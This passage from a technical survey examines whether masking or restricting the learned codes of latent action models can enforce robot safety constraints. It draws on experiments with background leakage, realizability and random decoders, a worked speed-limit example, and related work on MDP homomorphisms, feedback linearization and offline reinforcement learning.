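The background can change a code as well. Xie, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Agent States for Latent Action Modeling*, tested this on four simulated bodies that move in front of natural videos. They edited pairs of frames so that only one thing changed. They measured how far the code shifted when they froze the background, $d_{\text{bg}}$, and when they froze the body, $d_{\text{agent}}$. The background's share of the response is $d_{\text{bg}}/(d_{\text{bg}} + d_{\text{agent}})$. In another test, they replaced the static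 parts of the background in both frames and compared the shift in the code with the typical distance between the codes of two random transitions.

They also changed the color of the body, and checked whether a model could match a frame to one with a similar pose and a different background. A match counted as correct if its pose was among the closest 1%. These two tests evaluate the model's representation of a single frame, not the code itself.

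| Model | Background's share of response to motion | Shift after swapping still background | Change after recoloring body | Correct pose matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAPO | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.02 | 18% |
| LAOM | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.15 | 40% |
| LAOM with *Olaf-World*'s alignment | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 37% |
| MaskLAM | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 49% |
| Agent-State LAM | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.01 | 63% |

LAPO predicts pixels, and LAOM predicts learned image features. MaskLAM receives an outline of the body. Xie and colleagues' Agent-State LAM compresses each frame into a short vector trained to distinguish that frame from its neighbors. This training favors what changes between frames, such as the pose, over a static background.

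LAPO's codes depended more on the background than on the body. A mask on such codes could block a movement in front of one background and allow the same movement in front of another. But the background videos in this test fill most of the frame, so the test is harsher than a typical robot workspace.

Here, adding *Olaf-World*'s alignment to LAOM left the effect of still backgrounds unchanged and made the other three measures slightly worse. Xie and colleagues traced this to the reference signal, which is the change in the video network's features. With so much background motion, a linear probe could not recover any information about the action from it. On real robot videos the signal did contain such information, and the same alignment lowered the error in predicting the hand's movement from continuous codes on all six datasets, for example from 0.59 to 0.35 on Bridge. For codebook entries,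 it lowered the error on four datasets and raised it on two.

These errors are fractions of the total variance, so they also measure how much a code leaves undetermined. With Agent-State LAM, which did best of the methods trained without action labels, a linear probe on the codebook entries left 28% to 69% of the variance in hand movement unexplained, depending on the dataset. Wrist rotation and gripper commands were still hard to recover. A designer who wants to forbid opening the gripper over a person's foot would need codes that capture gripper commands.

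Discrete codes can also capture the robot's appearance. In *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It*, Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested LAPA, the codebook model from Ye and colleagues, on pairs of videos in which two robots make the same movement. They inferred a code from a frame of the original robot and a later frame of the other one, then used the forward model to predict what follows the original frame, given that code. If the code had held only the movement, the prediction would have shown the original robot in its new position, but it looked like the other robot. In real use the robot stays the same throughout a movement, so the test exaggerates the problem, but it shows that a small codebook isn't enough to keep appearance out of the codes.

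Lee and colleagues proved that, for linear models trained with the standard loss, if the surroundings change in ways that the earlier frame doesn't reveal, the best code always includes some information about the change. This is because the forward model gets information about the change only through the code.

### Codes that the robot can't carry out

A code can keep its meaning and still be impossible to carry out. "Lift the cube" is no use when the cube is out of reach. Ki and colleagues measure this with a realization error:

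$$\delta(s,z) = \inf_{s' \in \mathcal{R}(s)} \lVert I(s,s') - z \rVert_2 .$$

Here $\mathcal{R}(s)$ is the set of states the robot can reach from $s$. The error is the distance between the chosen code and the nearest code for something the robot could do. A code is realizable in a state if this distance is small.

They estimated the error for one model on one simulated task, the arm with the cube. They took codes that the arm had produced in one state and searched for short command sequences that would produce the same codes from other states. They started with the original sequences, sequences recorded in similar states, and variations on both, then repeatedly kept the best and varied them again.

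A code counted as unrealizable if the smallest error found was above 3.14. This threshold is halfway between the 90th percentile of the errors when the search starts in the code's own state without the known solution and the 10th percentile when it starts elsewhere. 73% of the codes were unrealizable when moved to another state.

The search may have missed solutions. When Ki and colleagues used four times as many candidates and more than twice as many rounds, the error for moved codes fell from 4.12 to 3.51, still above the threshold. They don't treat a failed search as proof that a code is unrealizable. The threshold depends partly on the errors it is meant to judge, so the 73% is best read as meaning most codes in this task.

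When the robot can't produce the outcome a code represents, the decoder still outputs a command and the robot makes some other movement. A mask that allows the code "push the cube gently" therefore also allows whatever the arm does when it can't push the cube gently. Ki and colleagues didn't record whether any of these other movements would be harmful.

Another test ran the same search at points on a straight line between two codes that were both realizable in the same state. The errors at these points were above the threshold (4.02 with the normal search and 3.69 with the larger one). This is a problem for continuous masks and projections, which move a choice a little way toward a permitted region. Moving a motor command this way gives another command that the robot can execute, but moving a code may give one that no longer matches any possible outcome. Training for reward can also push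 a policy toward such codes.

In their last diagnostic, they looked for different ways to reach the same outcome. For each of 12 starting states, they picked 8 outcomes and searched 20 times for command sequences that led to each one, steering each search away from solutions already found. For 95% of the outcomes, they found at least two substantially different sequences, meaning sequences farther apart than 40% of the pairs of sequences from that state.

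The inverse model labels the outcome, so all the action sequences that reach it get the same code. Banning the code bans all of them, and if the code is allowed, the decoder determines which one is executed. Ki and colleagues compared outcomes only by position, so two sequences that put the arm and the cube in the same place counted as equal even if one was faster or pressed harder. They didn't measure speed or force, but if a gentle sequence and a rough one share a code, a list of codes can't forbid the rough one and allow the gentle one.

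### Evidence that codes can be consistent

In some settings the codes keep their meaning well. The CoinRun decoder that Bruce and colleagues fitted ignored the current image, so it would hardly have worked if "jump" had a different code on every level.

CLAW gives further evidence. During training, a second prediction of the later frame uses the code alone, without the earlier frame. If it succeeds, the code must contain part of the later picture, and training pushes the inverse model to remove it. Ayalew and colleagues looked up the nearest neighbors of individual codes. These showed similar hand movements with quite different objects, while the neighbors from three other models more often mixed up the movement with the scene. They also applied a sequence of codes from one video to the first frame of another. In the generated video, the gripper followed the original path, and the objects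 moved differently, as they should in a different arrangement. Both results come from inspecting examples, so they don't give a failure rate.

A third test does give numbers. Ayalew and colleagues collected groups of eight transitions with the same true action, took the code from one of them, and used it to predict what happens in another. If the prediction error is $e_{\text{own}}$ in the code's own scene and $e_{\text{new}}$ in the other scene, the leakage score is

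$$\text{leakage} = \frac{e_{\text{new}} - e_{\text{own}}}{e_{\text{new}} + e_{\text{own}}}$$

This formula leaves out a small constant that prevents division by zero. A score of zero means the code works as well in the new scene as in its own, and 0.5 means the error is three times as large. CLAW's average scores in four games were 0.17, 0.28, 0.48 and 0.51, compared with 0.35, 0.42, 0.50 and 0.68 for LAPO. AdaWorld scored 0.01 in Crafter, but only because its predictions barely used the code. Even the better codes lost a good deal of accuracy in new scenes.

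The most practical evidence comes from policies that act by choosing codes. In Crafter, a policy chose a code at each step, and a program executed the command paired with the nearest code in 20 annotated recordings. This can work only if similar codes correspond to the same command in different worlds. The agent collected wood in 86% of 200 random worlds, compared with 25% for random play. On a simulated robot arm, the same approach closed a drawer in 42% of trials and opened one in 13.5%. A policy can still succeed at a task if the program occasionally looks up the wrong command, but a single wrong lookup may make a mask fail.

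Lee and colleagues analyzed two ways to make codes more consistent. One is to infer the code from a movement in one context and use it to predict the same movement in another:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cross}} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert o' - F(o, I(\tilde o, \tilde o')) \rVert^2 ,$$

where $(o,o')$ and $(\tilde o,\tilde o')$ show the same movement, for example from two cameras. This loss removes the freedom in the relabeling proof. If codes 3 and 5 trade places in only one of the two contexts, the forward model predicts the wrong movement and the loss rises. It needs paired recordings, however, and it can only enforce consistency across the contexts that the pairs cover.

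The other way is to train the codes to predict something that doesn't depend on the background, such as the true command or the motion of the pixels. If $z$ and $\tilde z$ are the codes for the same movement in two contexts, Lee and colleagues proved for linear models that

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert W(z-\tilde z)\rVert^2 \le 6\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{target}} + 3\eta .$$

$W$ is the linear map that predicts the target from the code, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{target}}$ is its average squared error, and $\eta$ limits how much the target changes with the context. If the error is small, the two codes must be close, but only in the directions that $W$ uses. A seven-number command can't constrain every direction of a 32-number code.

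Both methods kept discrete codes consistent in a small grid world with a row of random pixels, whereas the codes from the standard loss became less consistent as the noise grew. Labels also helped in the tests by Xie and colleagues, where the background's share of the response fell from 0.40 to 0.25 when LAOM had true commands for 2.6% of its training transitions.

A code that produces the same movement in every state can still be unsafe in some of them, because safety depends on what is in the way. Jiang and colleagues took the codes for driving forward and then turning left from one video and applied them to a scene where the same path would end in a collision. The codes kept their meaning, and the model sometimes removed or altered the obstacle, which allowed the movement to continue.

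## When does forbidding a code forbid the right behavior?

A designer who already has a test for motor commands can turn it into a test for codes by decoding each code and testing the result. Write $D(s,z)$ for the command that a deterministic decoder produces from code $z$ in state $s$. With the safety function $\varphi$ and the safe command set $\mathbb{A}_\varphi(s)$ that Krasowski and colleagues defined, the permitted codes are

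$$\mathbb{Z}_\varphi(s) = \{z \mid D(s,z) \in \mathbb{A}_\varphi(s)\} = \{z \mid \varphi(s, D(s,z)) = 1\}.$$

An agent that picks only from this set can still give every safe command the decoder can produce in that state, but no unsafe ones. Some systems already have such a decoder. *LASER* (2026), a method for reinforcement learning from recorded data, uses one that always gives the same command for the same state and code, so all the randomness in the agent's behavior comes from sampling codes.

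The set of permitted codes can be empty even when safe commands exist. If braking is the only safe command, and the decoder learned from recordings in which the arm never brakes, there may be no code for it. The induction argument for safety needs at least one safe command in every state that could follow. For an agent that acts only through codes, the requirement becomes

$$\varphi(s, D(s,z)) = 1 \;\Rightarrow\; s' \in \mathbb{S}_s \ \text{ and } \ \mathbb{Z}_\varphi(s') \neq \emptyset.$$

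Requiring a safe code is stricter than requiring a safe command, because every safe code gives a safe command but the decoder may be unable to produce some safe commands. The designer has to compute $\varphi$ for the commands that the decoder can produce, or add a code that hands control to a braking controller.

A fixed mask permits the same set of codes in every state. It can be faithful only if $\mathbb{Z}_\varphi(s)$ is the same in every state the robot can reach, so each code must be safe in all of those states or in none. If a code is safe in some and unsafe in others, permitting it misses violations and banning it blocks safe behavior. The largest fixed mask that misses no violations is the intersection $\bigcap_s \mathbb{Z}_\varphi(s)$, which may be very small.

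### A speed limit at different heights

Picture a robot hand that moves down toward a table, with a camera in its palm. The table looks bigger as the hand gets closer, and the relative growth per second equals the hand's speed divided by its height. A code learned from such video could plausibly stand for this visible rate of growth. The decoder then has to multiply by the height $h$ to get a speed:

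$$v = D(h,z) = hz,$$

with $h$ between 0.25 and 1 m and $z$ between 0 and 1. If the speed limit is 0.25 m/s, the permitted codes are those with

$$z \le \frac{0.25}{h}.$$

At a height of 1 m, $z$ can be at most 0.25. At 0.25 m, every code is fine.

A designer who tested the codes only near the table would therefore permit all of them, and the hand could start its descent at 1 m/s, four times the limit. A fixed bound of 0.5 would still allow violations at any height above 0.5 m. The highest bound that is safe everywhere is 0.25, but near the table it allows only 0.0625 m/s, a quarter of the limit. Moving at the maximum permitted speed, the hand descends from 1 m to 0.25 m in 3 seconds with the state-dependent mask and about 5.5 seconds with the fixed bound of 0.25.

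This assumes that the formula $hz$ matches the decoder exactly. A real decoder is a neural network, and the mask may rely on a simpler approximation of it. If the real command can differ from $hz$ by up to 0.05 m/s, the mask must ensure that $hz + 0.05 \le 0.25$, so the bound drops to $z \le 0.2/h$.

| Height | Largest permitted $z$ | Speed at a fixed bound of 0.25 | Largest permitted $z$ with decoder error | Intended speed at a fixed bound of 0.2 |
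|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 0.25 | 0.25 m/s | 0.2 | 0.2 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 0.5 | 0.125 m/s | 0.4 | 0.1 m/s |
| 0.25 m | 1 | 0.0625 m/s | 0.8 | 0.05 m/s |

In the bottom right cell, the intended speed is no larger than the possible error, so the hand might not come down at all. The error also makes the state-dependent mask somewhat unfaithful. At 1 m, the mask blocks $z = 0.22$, which could give any speed from 0.17 to 0.27 m/s and would usually be acceptable. A program that runs the real decoder doesn't need this margin, because it can read the command. Both that program and a filter on commands would still need a margin for any difference between the commanded and actual speeds.

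### When one code gives several commands

Some decoders are random. Suppose the code for closing a lid decodes to a press of 10 N nine times in ten and 60 N otherwise, and the limit is 50 N. Banning the code blocks nine acceptable presses for every unacceptable one, but permitting it gives about a 65% chance of at least one violation over ten presses. The average force is 15 N, so a mask that tested the decoder's average output would permit the code.

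For a random decoder $\Psi(a \mid s,z)$, a mask on codes can be faithful in state $s$ only if

$$\Pr_{a \sim \Psi(\cdot \mid s,z)}\big[\varphi(s,a) = 1\big] \in \{0, 1\} \quad \text{for every code } z.$$

Recomputing the mask for each state doesn't help with the lid, because the same code produces both the good and the bad presses in the same state. A threshold, such as permitting codes with less than a 5% chance of a violation, doesn't help either, because it only determines whether the mask blocks both kinds of press or allows both.

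The program can avoid this problem by drawing the decoder's random number first and treating it as part of the code, so that the mask can ban only the combinations that give 60 N. Alternatively, it can check the force after the decoder has produced a command.

A deterministic decoder can cause the same problem if the mask is computed without one of the decoder's inputs. UniLAP's decoder, for example, receives the robot's joint readings as well as image features. The same code can therefore produce different commands for two arm positions that look alike in the camera image, but a mask computed from the image alone has to allow or forbid the code for both.

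### Command limits and outcome constraints

The state enters the formula for permitted codes through the decoder and the safety function. Which of the two matters depends on the decoder and the kind of constraint.

| Decoder | Same command limit in every state | Outcome constraint |
|---|---|---|
| State-marginal, $D(z)$ | A fixed mask is faithful | The mask needs the state, because one command can have different outcomes |
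| State-conditioned, $D(s,z)$ | The mask usually needs the state, because one code can give different commands | The mask usually needs the state for both reasons |

With a state-marginal decoder and a constant command limit $\mathbb{A}$, the permitted set is $\{z \mid D(z) \in \mathbb{A}\}$, which doesn't depend on the state $s$. So the designer can decode each code once before deployment and store the permitted ones. If the hand's decoder were $v = z$, the speed limit would be $z \le 0.25$ at every height. A limit that changes with the situation, such as a lower speed near people, would make the mask state-dependent again.

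Checking an outcome constraint requires the state, whether the check applies to codes or to commands. For example, the shield for the water tank must read the water level before it can permit opening the valve.

A state-conditioned decoder can sometimes do this work for the mask. Suppose the hand must never be on course to reach the table in less than two seconds. At its current speed, it will arrive after

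$$\frac{h}{v} = \frac{h}{hz} = \frac{1}{z}$$

seconds, so the constraint is $z \le 0.5$ at every height. A fixed mask on codes is faithful here, while the same rule written for speeds is $v \le h/2$ and changes as the hand descends. The height hasn't become irrelevant, since the decoder uses it. This is about the best case for constraints on codes: the code happens to represent the very thing that the designer wants to limit. Nothing in the usual training loss makes that happen, and codes in trained models often shift from one scene to another.

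### What a code can carry

A code learned from video labels an outcome, so even a perfect state-dependent mask can separate two commands only if their outcomes differ. Ki and colleagues proved two theorems about when choosing among codes can earn as much reward as choosing among commands, and these theorems lead to a similar result for safety costs.

They start from a set of recorded transitions and build two decision processes from it. In one, the action is the recorded command, and in the other it is the code $z = I(s,s')$ that the inverse model assigns to the transition. Any action that nobody recorded in a given state leads to a dead end with no reward. They then make these assumptions:

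- The world is deterministic, so a command in a given state always leads to the same next state.
- In a given state, each recorded code stands for exactly one recorded next state, written $F_{\mathcal{B}}(s,z)$.
- The policy $\pi_z$ chooses only codes that appear in the recordings for the current state.
- The decoder $\Psi^*(a \mid s,z)$ receives the state. It picks among the commands that led from $s$ to $F_{\mathcal{B}}(s,z)$ in the recordings, in proportion to how often each one did.

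Under these assumptions, a policy's expected return over codes equals its return after decoding:

$$J_{\text{codes}}(\pi_z) = J_{\text{real}}(\Psi^* \circ \pi_z).$$

An improvement in the space of codes is therefore a real improvement. The proof only needs to compare single steps, because two processes with the same transitions and average rewards have the same long-run value. The transitions match because every command that the decoder can pick has led to $F_{\mathcal{B}}(s,z)$ before, and in a deterministic world it will do so again. The average rewards match because the decoder picks commands with the same frequencies as the recordings.

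The best policy over codes can be worse than the best policy over commands, even when returns are equal in both processes. In an example from Ki and colleagues, two commands lead to the same next state, but one earns a reward of 1 and the other earns 0. The commands share a code, and if both are equally common in the recordings, the decoder picks each half the time. The return is then 1/2 in both processes, as the theorem requires, but a policy that chose the command directly would get 1.

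Their other theorem rules this out under the added assumption that the reward depends only on the state and the next state, so $r(s,a,s') = r(s,s')$. The best policy over codes then decodes to the best policy among those that use only recorded state-command pairs.

The counterpart for costs is a derivation from these definitions, not a result that Ki and colleagues state. Let $c(s,a,s')$ be the cost of a transition, for instance 1 if it breaks a rule and 0 if it doesn't. The codes can carry this cost if some function $c_Z$ gives the right value from the state and the code alone:

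$$c_Z\big(s, I(s,s')\big) = c(s,a,s') \quad \text{for every recorded transition.}$$

If each code stands for one next state, such a function exists exactly when the cost depends only on the state and its successor.

In one direction, suppose that the cost does depend only on these two. Then $c_Z(s,z) = c(s, F_{\mathcal{B}}(s,z))$ works, because the code identifies the successor. In the other direction, suppose that $c_Z$ exists and that commands $a_1$ and $a_2$ both lead from $s$ to $s'$. They share the code $z = I(s,s')$, so

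$$c(s,a_1,s') = c_Z(s,z) = c(s,a_2,s').$$

The choice of command can't have made a difference to the cost.

The lid fails this condition if the state consists only of positions. Pressing with 10 N and pressing with 60 N both end with a closed lid, so they share a code, but the first costs 0 and the second costs 1. The equality of returns still holds when a cost replaces the reward, because it doesn't depend on what determines the reward. The expected cost of closing the lid is therefore 0.1 whether computed from the codes or from the decoded commands. A designer can compute this average correctly but can't lower it by choosing among codes if only this one closes the lid. If the expected cost must stay below 0.05, no policy that always closes the lid with this code can comply, although one that always presses with 10 N would.

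Knocking over a glass or leaving the permitted workspace usually shows in the positions before and after a step, so rules on codes can forbid them. The same is true of average speed over a step, which is the distance moved divided by a fixed duration. Peak force, motor torque and the highest speed within a step generally don't show in those positions. A designer could add a force reading to the state, but a code learned from video frames would still omit it because the frames don't contain the reading.

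Even when each code can be assigned a cost, that cost, $c_Z(s,z)$, depends on the state, so the mask usually must depend on the state too. A fixed mask also requires each code to have the same cost in every state where it can occur.

#### Longer gaps and imperfect decoders

In practice, Ki and colleagues compute codes from frames three steps apart, and the robot executes only the first decoded command before choosing again. They extend the equality of returns to this case, but the condition on costs is harder to meet. Two recordings can start and end in the same states even though the robot goes around a glass in one and through it in the other. Both get the same code, so the code doesn't determine what happens at the next step, even in a deterministic world.

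Using adjacent frames would restore the match between code and next state, but it greatly lowered success rates. When the gap between frames shrank from three steps to one, success fell from 62% to 2% in moving a cube, from 49% to 4% for a simulated four-legged robot in a maze, and from 29% to 0% in Scene, another manipulation task. Adjacent frames often differ too little for the inverse model to extract the action.

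Ki and colleagues also bound the error when the decoder is imperfect or the world is random. With a cost between 0 and 1 in place of the reward, their bound reads

$$\big| C_{\text{real}} - C_{\text{codes}} \big| \le \frac{\bar\epsilon_c}{1-\gamma} + \frac{2\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\, \bar\epsilon_p .$$

$C$ is the expected total cost, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which gives later costs less weight. $\bar\epsilon_c$ is the mismatch in cost per step, and $\bar\epsilon_p$ is the mismatch in next-state probabilities, both averaged over the states the robot visits. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a probability mismatch of 0.001 allows the total cost to differ by almost 20, when the total can be at most 100. This is a worst-case bound, but it is much too loose to certify that a rare violation stays rare.

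### The decoder depends on the number of labels

The theorems rely on a decoder that receives the state. In the other two settings that Ki and colleagues tested, as on the cube task, such a decoder helped only when labels were plentiful. Within each setting, they kept the codes the same and varied only the decoder and its labels.

| Task | Decoder | All data labeled | 5% labeled | 1% labeled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
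| Scene | State-marginal | 25% | 29% | 24% |
| Scene | State-conditioned | 38% | 20% | 16% |
| Maze | State-marginal | 48% | 49% | 44% |
| Maze | State-conditioned | 52% | 27% | 38% |

The figures are success rates. Not all the gaps are clear, since the two decoders in the maze are only about one standard deviation apart with 1% of the data labeled. But the gaps are in the same direction on every task.

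Ki and colleagues note that their argument doesn't strictly require the decoder to receive the state. A state-marginal decoder is enough if its command always produces the outcome that the code represents. If the reward depends only on outcomes, it doesn't matter which of several suitable commands the decoder gives.

Someone with few labeled recordings will therefore probably end up with a state-marginal decoder, and a constant command limit then becomes a fixed list of codes. The designer should compile that list by decoding the codes rather than from their appearance in video, because the decoder gives the same command even where that command no longer produces the movement in the video.

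### Similar problems in older fields

Researchers were recoding actions by state long before latent action models. Ravindran and Barto, in *SMDP Homomorphisms*, studied when a simplified decision problem can stand in for a full one. Van der Pol, Kipf and colleagues (2020), in *Plannable Approximations to MDP Homomorphisms*, give the definition for deterministic worlds. A map $f$ sends each state to an abstract state, and every state has its own map $g_s$ from actions to abstract actions. Bars mark the transitions and rewards of the simplified problem, which must match those of the full one:

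$$T(s,a) = s' \;\Rightarrow\; \bar T\big(f(s), g_s(a)\big) = f(s'), \qquad \bar R\big(f(s), g_s(a)\big) = R(s,a).$$

A square grid with the goal in the northeast corner is symmetric about the diagonal through the goal, so a step east from one square is equivalent to a step north from its mirror image. The simplified problem treats the two squares as one and the two steps as one action. Its best policy translates back into a best policy for the full grid.

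*Compositional Behavioral Semantics for State Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits such a mapping into a state abstraction and an adapter. The adapter takes the agent's action and the current observation and outputs an action that the underlying system accepts. A state-conditioned decoder is one such adapter.

Neither condition concerns safety. If there is a puddle on one side of the diagonal and the reward counts only reaching the goal, the two steps are still equivalent for the reward, but one of them goes through water. A ban on the abstract action blocks both steps or neither. A faithful ban needs a third condition, on safety cost, $\bar c(f(s), g_s(a)) = c(s,a)$, which would stop the simplification from merging the two steps. Van der Pol and colleagues trained networks to satisfy the conditions on transitions and rewards, and proved that a loss of zero gives an exact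 match in a deterministic world if the training data contain every state-action pair. By the same logic, a safety cost would need its own term in the loss, but the standard loss for latent action models has no term for reward or safety.

#### Limits on a car's real inputs

Control engineers ran into the translation problem with feedback linearization, a technique that replaces a system's real inputs with new ones that make its motion simple. Tiriolo and Lucia (2024), in *A Feedback Linearized Model Predictive Control Strategy for Input-Constrained Self-Driving Cars*, used it to steer a small car along a path. The real inputs $u$ are the forward speed, at most 1 m/s, and the rate at which the front wheels turn, at most 10 radians per second. The new input $w$ is the velocity of a point just ahead of the car, and a formula converts it into real inputs:

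$$u = M^{-1}(\eta)\, w,$$

where $\eta$ contains the car's heading and the angle of its front wheels. In effect, this is a state-conditioned decoder with a formula that the designer knows exactly.

The limits on the real inputs form a rectangle that never changes. Translated to $w$, it becomes a parallelogram that rotates and changes size with $\eta$:

$$\mathbb{U}(\eta) = \{w \mid L(\eta)\, w \le b\},$$

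where $b$ lists the limits. With the dimensions from the experiments, and the car and its wheels both pointing east, the point can move east at up to 1 m/s and north at up to 3.5 m/s, because turning the wheels swings it sideways. When the car points north, moving the point north at 3.5 m/s would require driving at 3.5 m/s, which breaks the speed limit.

Tiriolo and Lucia also computed the intersection over all angles, which is a disc with a radius of 1 m/s for this car, so a fixed limit would give up most of the sideways range. Their controller measures $\eta$ and uses the exact parallelogram for the next input. It uses the disc for the later steps of its plan, because predicting the future angles would make the optimization much harder. A planner for the robot hand could do the same, with $z \le 0.25/h$ for the next code and $z \le 0.25$ for later codes, when it hasn't predicted the height.

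Learned models can use the same technique. Mjalled and Mönnigmann (2026), in *Learning Control-Affine Reduced-Order Models via Autoencoders*, compress a system's state into a short vector $x$ and learn functions $\alpha$ and $B$ such that $x_{k+1} = \alpha(x_k) + B(x_k)u_k$. A new input $v$ then determines the real input through

$$u_k = B^{R}(x_k)\big(\bar A x_k + \bar B v_k - \alpha(x_k)\big),$$

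where $\bar A$ and $\bar B$ describe the simple behavior that the designer wants and $B^R$ is a right inverse of $B$. A constant limit on $u$ again becomes a limit on $v$ that changes with $x$, and it is now only as accurate as the learned functions. The method also requires that $x$ have no more dimensions than $u$.

If $x$ has fewer dimensions than $u$, many real inputs lead to the same next $x$. The formula that Mjalled and Mönnigmann use gives the smallest of them. This suggests a partial remedy for the lid, where a gentle press and a rough one share a code. A designer can build the decoder to favor the gentle one.

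#### Leaving some actions outside the code

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Action Reparameterization for Efficient Agent Inference*, worked with language-model agents that act by writing text, such as calls to a search tool. To save computation, they replace recurring stretches of text with single learned symbols. A symbol may stand for several stretches only if they are interchangeable. Whatever has happened so far, written $h$, continuing with one stretch $a$ must lead to roughly the same result as continuing with another, $a'$:

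$$\mathcal{T}(h, a) \approx \mathcal{T}(h, a'),$$

where $\mathcal{T}$ gives what happens next. Huang and colleagues describe this as requiring that a symbol's effect not vary with the context.

For safety, the formula and the verbal description set separate requirements. The formula compares two stretches of behavior after the same history, so it ensures that banning the symbol after that history doesn't forbid behaviors with different effects. This corresponds to the condition that a cost depend only on the state and its successor. But the symbol can still have different effects after different histories. A fixed ban therefore needs the stronger property in the verbal description, that the symbol has the same effect in every context.

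Testing every possible history is infeasible, so the method measures how predictable the next word is after each stretch of text. Stretches with a predictable continuation can become symbols, while search queries and other task-specific arguments stay as ordinary text. If the predictability threshold is too loose, a symbol can replace the query, and the search fails. Predictability doesn't measure safety, however, because a routine command that deletes files might always have the same continuation.

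A robot designer could likewise keep force out of the code. The code would stand for "press the lid", and the policy would output the force as a separate number. A 50 N limit would then apply to that number, so the designer wouldn't need to ban the code.

### An exact mask repeats the command check

To find which codes are permitted in a state, a program needs the decoder, the safety function for commands, and any state information they use. With eight codes, as in Genie, it can decode all of them at every step and test the resulting commands. With ELA's $10^{61}$ combinations, it would have to work as a command filter that decodes the code the policy proposes, tests the command, and gets another code from the policy if the test fails.

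The ray and generator masks that Stolz and colleagues developed need a convex safe set, but with continuous codes, the set of permitted codes may not be convex even when the set of safe commands is. Suppose a decoder turns the codes 0, 0.5 and 1 into speeds of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.2 m/s. Under a limit of 0.25 m/s, codes 0 and 1 are safe, but 0.5, which lies between them, is not. The hand avoids this problem only because its speed is proportional to $z$ at any given height.

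If a decoder produces several commands from one code, an exact mask has to test the whole sequence before the robot executes any of it, which requires predicting the state for the later commands. A check on commands can test each one just before the robot executes it, using the state the robot has reached.

A designer could train a network to predict $\varphi(s, D(s,z))$ directly and skip the decoding at run time. But the training labels would have to come from the decoder and the command test, and the predictor's errors would require a safety margin, like the decoder error in the hand example. Unless the decoder can output only permitted commands, an exact mask on codes applies the same command test at an earlier step. If $\varphi$ wrongly accepts a command, the mask permits every code that decodes to it.

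## What is gained by restricting or penalizing the codes?

An exact mask on codes repeats the command test, so restricting or penalizing codes is worthwhile only if it has some other benefit. One possible benefit is that a person can examine a small codebook entry by entry. Another is that a masked policy never proposes a forbidden code, even early in training. If the codes come from demonstrations, a robot that explores by choosing codes will mostly make movements that people have already made. And since a code represents a visible change, one list of forbidden codes might work for several robots.

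A designer could realistically inspect a codebook like Genie's, which has eight entries. Decoding each entry in 50 representative scenes would produce 400 short clips, which the designer could watch in an afternoon. This would reveal many bad codes, but it couldn't show that a code is safe in unchecked scenes. With a state-marginal decoder and a constant command limit, the designer has to check only eight commands. Nobody could inspect ELA's code strings or continuous codes this way.

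Sharing one list between robots looks harder. With UniLAP's separate decoders, a code that stays within a speed limit on one arm may exceed it on another. A rule about a visible outcome, such as not knocking over a glass, might carry over if the codes mean the same thing for both robots. But Lee and colleagues found that LAPA's codes also encoded the robot's appearance, so a designer would have to recheck the list on each robot.

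A masked policy doesn't have to learn to avoid the forbidden codes by trial and error, but another code may still decode to nearly the same command. Most of the research concerns the remaining benefit, which is keeping the policy close to demonstrated behavior.

### Keeping the policy within the data

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy from a fixed set of recordings, without letting the robot try anything. The policy looks for commands with a high estimated value $Q(s,a)$, the expected sum of future rewards. For commands that don't appear in the data, the estimate can be far too high, and the policy is then drawn to those commands. Researchers therefore try to keep the policy within the data support. If $\pi_\beta$ is the behavior that produced the recordings, the constraint is

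$$\text{supp}\, \pi(\cdot \mid s) \subseteq \text{supp}\, \pi_\beta(\cdot \mid s) \quad \text{for every } s,$$

where $\text{supp}$ means the set of commands with a probability above zero.

Zhou, Bajracharya and Held (2020), in *PLAS*, enforced this constraint through the codes, and later methods build on their idea. An encoder $q(z \mid s,a)$ turns each recorded state and command into a distribution over codes, and a decoder $p(a \mid s,z)$ reconstructs the command. Training maximizes

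$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z \mid s,a)}\big[\log p(a \mid s,z)\big] - D_{\text{KL}}\big(q(z \mid s,a)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\big).$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second keeps the codes close to a standard Gaussian. The policy learns to choose codes whose coordinates all lie between −2 and 2, within two standard deviations of zero. Codes in this range were common in training, so they should decode to commands like those recorded in similar states. A wider range may let through unfamiliar commands, while a narrower one leaves the policy fewer choices. Zhou and colleagues tried limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 3, and found that 2 worked well on most datasets and 0.5 worked best on two.

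Other methods use a penalty to keep the policy near the data. Zhou and colleagues point out that one of them, BEAR, almost never satisfies its own constraint in practice. They compared BEAR with a policy that chooses codes, using a real robot that had to slide its gripper along the edge of a cloth. The data came from about 7,000 steps of earlier training and five expert runs. BEAR did reasonably well at first but soon got worse, while the policy that chose codes ended up about as good as the expert.

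They also tried letting the policy adjust each decoded command, which ranges from −1 to 1, by up to a set amount. A simulated one-legged hopper scored 32.9 with no adjustment, 35.5 with adjustments of up to 0.05, and 2.5 with adjustments of up to 0.2. A simulated walker did best with adjustments of up to 0.1, scoring 66.9 compared with 44.6 without any. Strictly confining the policy to the data can therefore reduce performance somewhat, but by much less than letting it leave the data can.

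The shape of the permitted region matters too. A Gaussian vector with many coordinates $d$ almost always has a length close to $\sqrt{d}$. With 100 coordinates, that is about 10, but the corners of a box from −2 to 2 are at a distance of 20 and its center is at zero. The box therefore contains many codes that the decoder has hardly ever seen. Im, Kolobov and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Policy Steering through One-Step Flow Policies*, instead rescale the policy's output $\ell(s)$ so that it always lies on a sphere:

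$$z = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{\ell(s)}{\lVert \ell(s) \rVert_2}.$$

Without the limit, the codes grew longer during training and success fell. A box from −2 to 2 also did worse than the sphere, because the policy often got stuck at the edge. With the sphere, the paper's method had the highest success rate on all four real-robot tasks tested, each with 50 demonstrations. It was also stable over a wide range of weights on its loss term, while a method that penalized commands worked well only near one weight on the corresponding penalty, and that weight differed between tasks.

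*LASER* restricts codes to a ball and adds a reward for keeping the choice of code varied. For fixed value estimates, the best policy has the density

$$\pi^\star(z \mid s) \propto \exp\big(Q(s,z)/\alpha\big) \quad \text{for } z \text{ in the ball},$$

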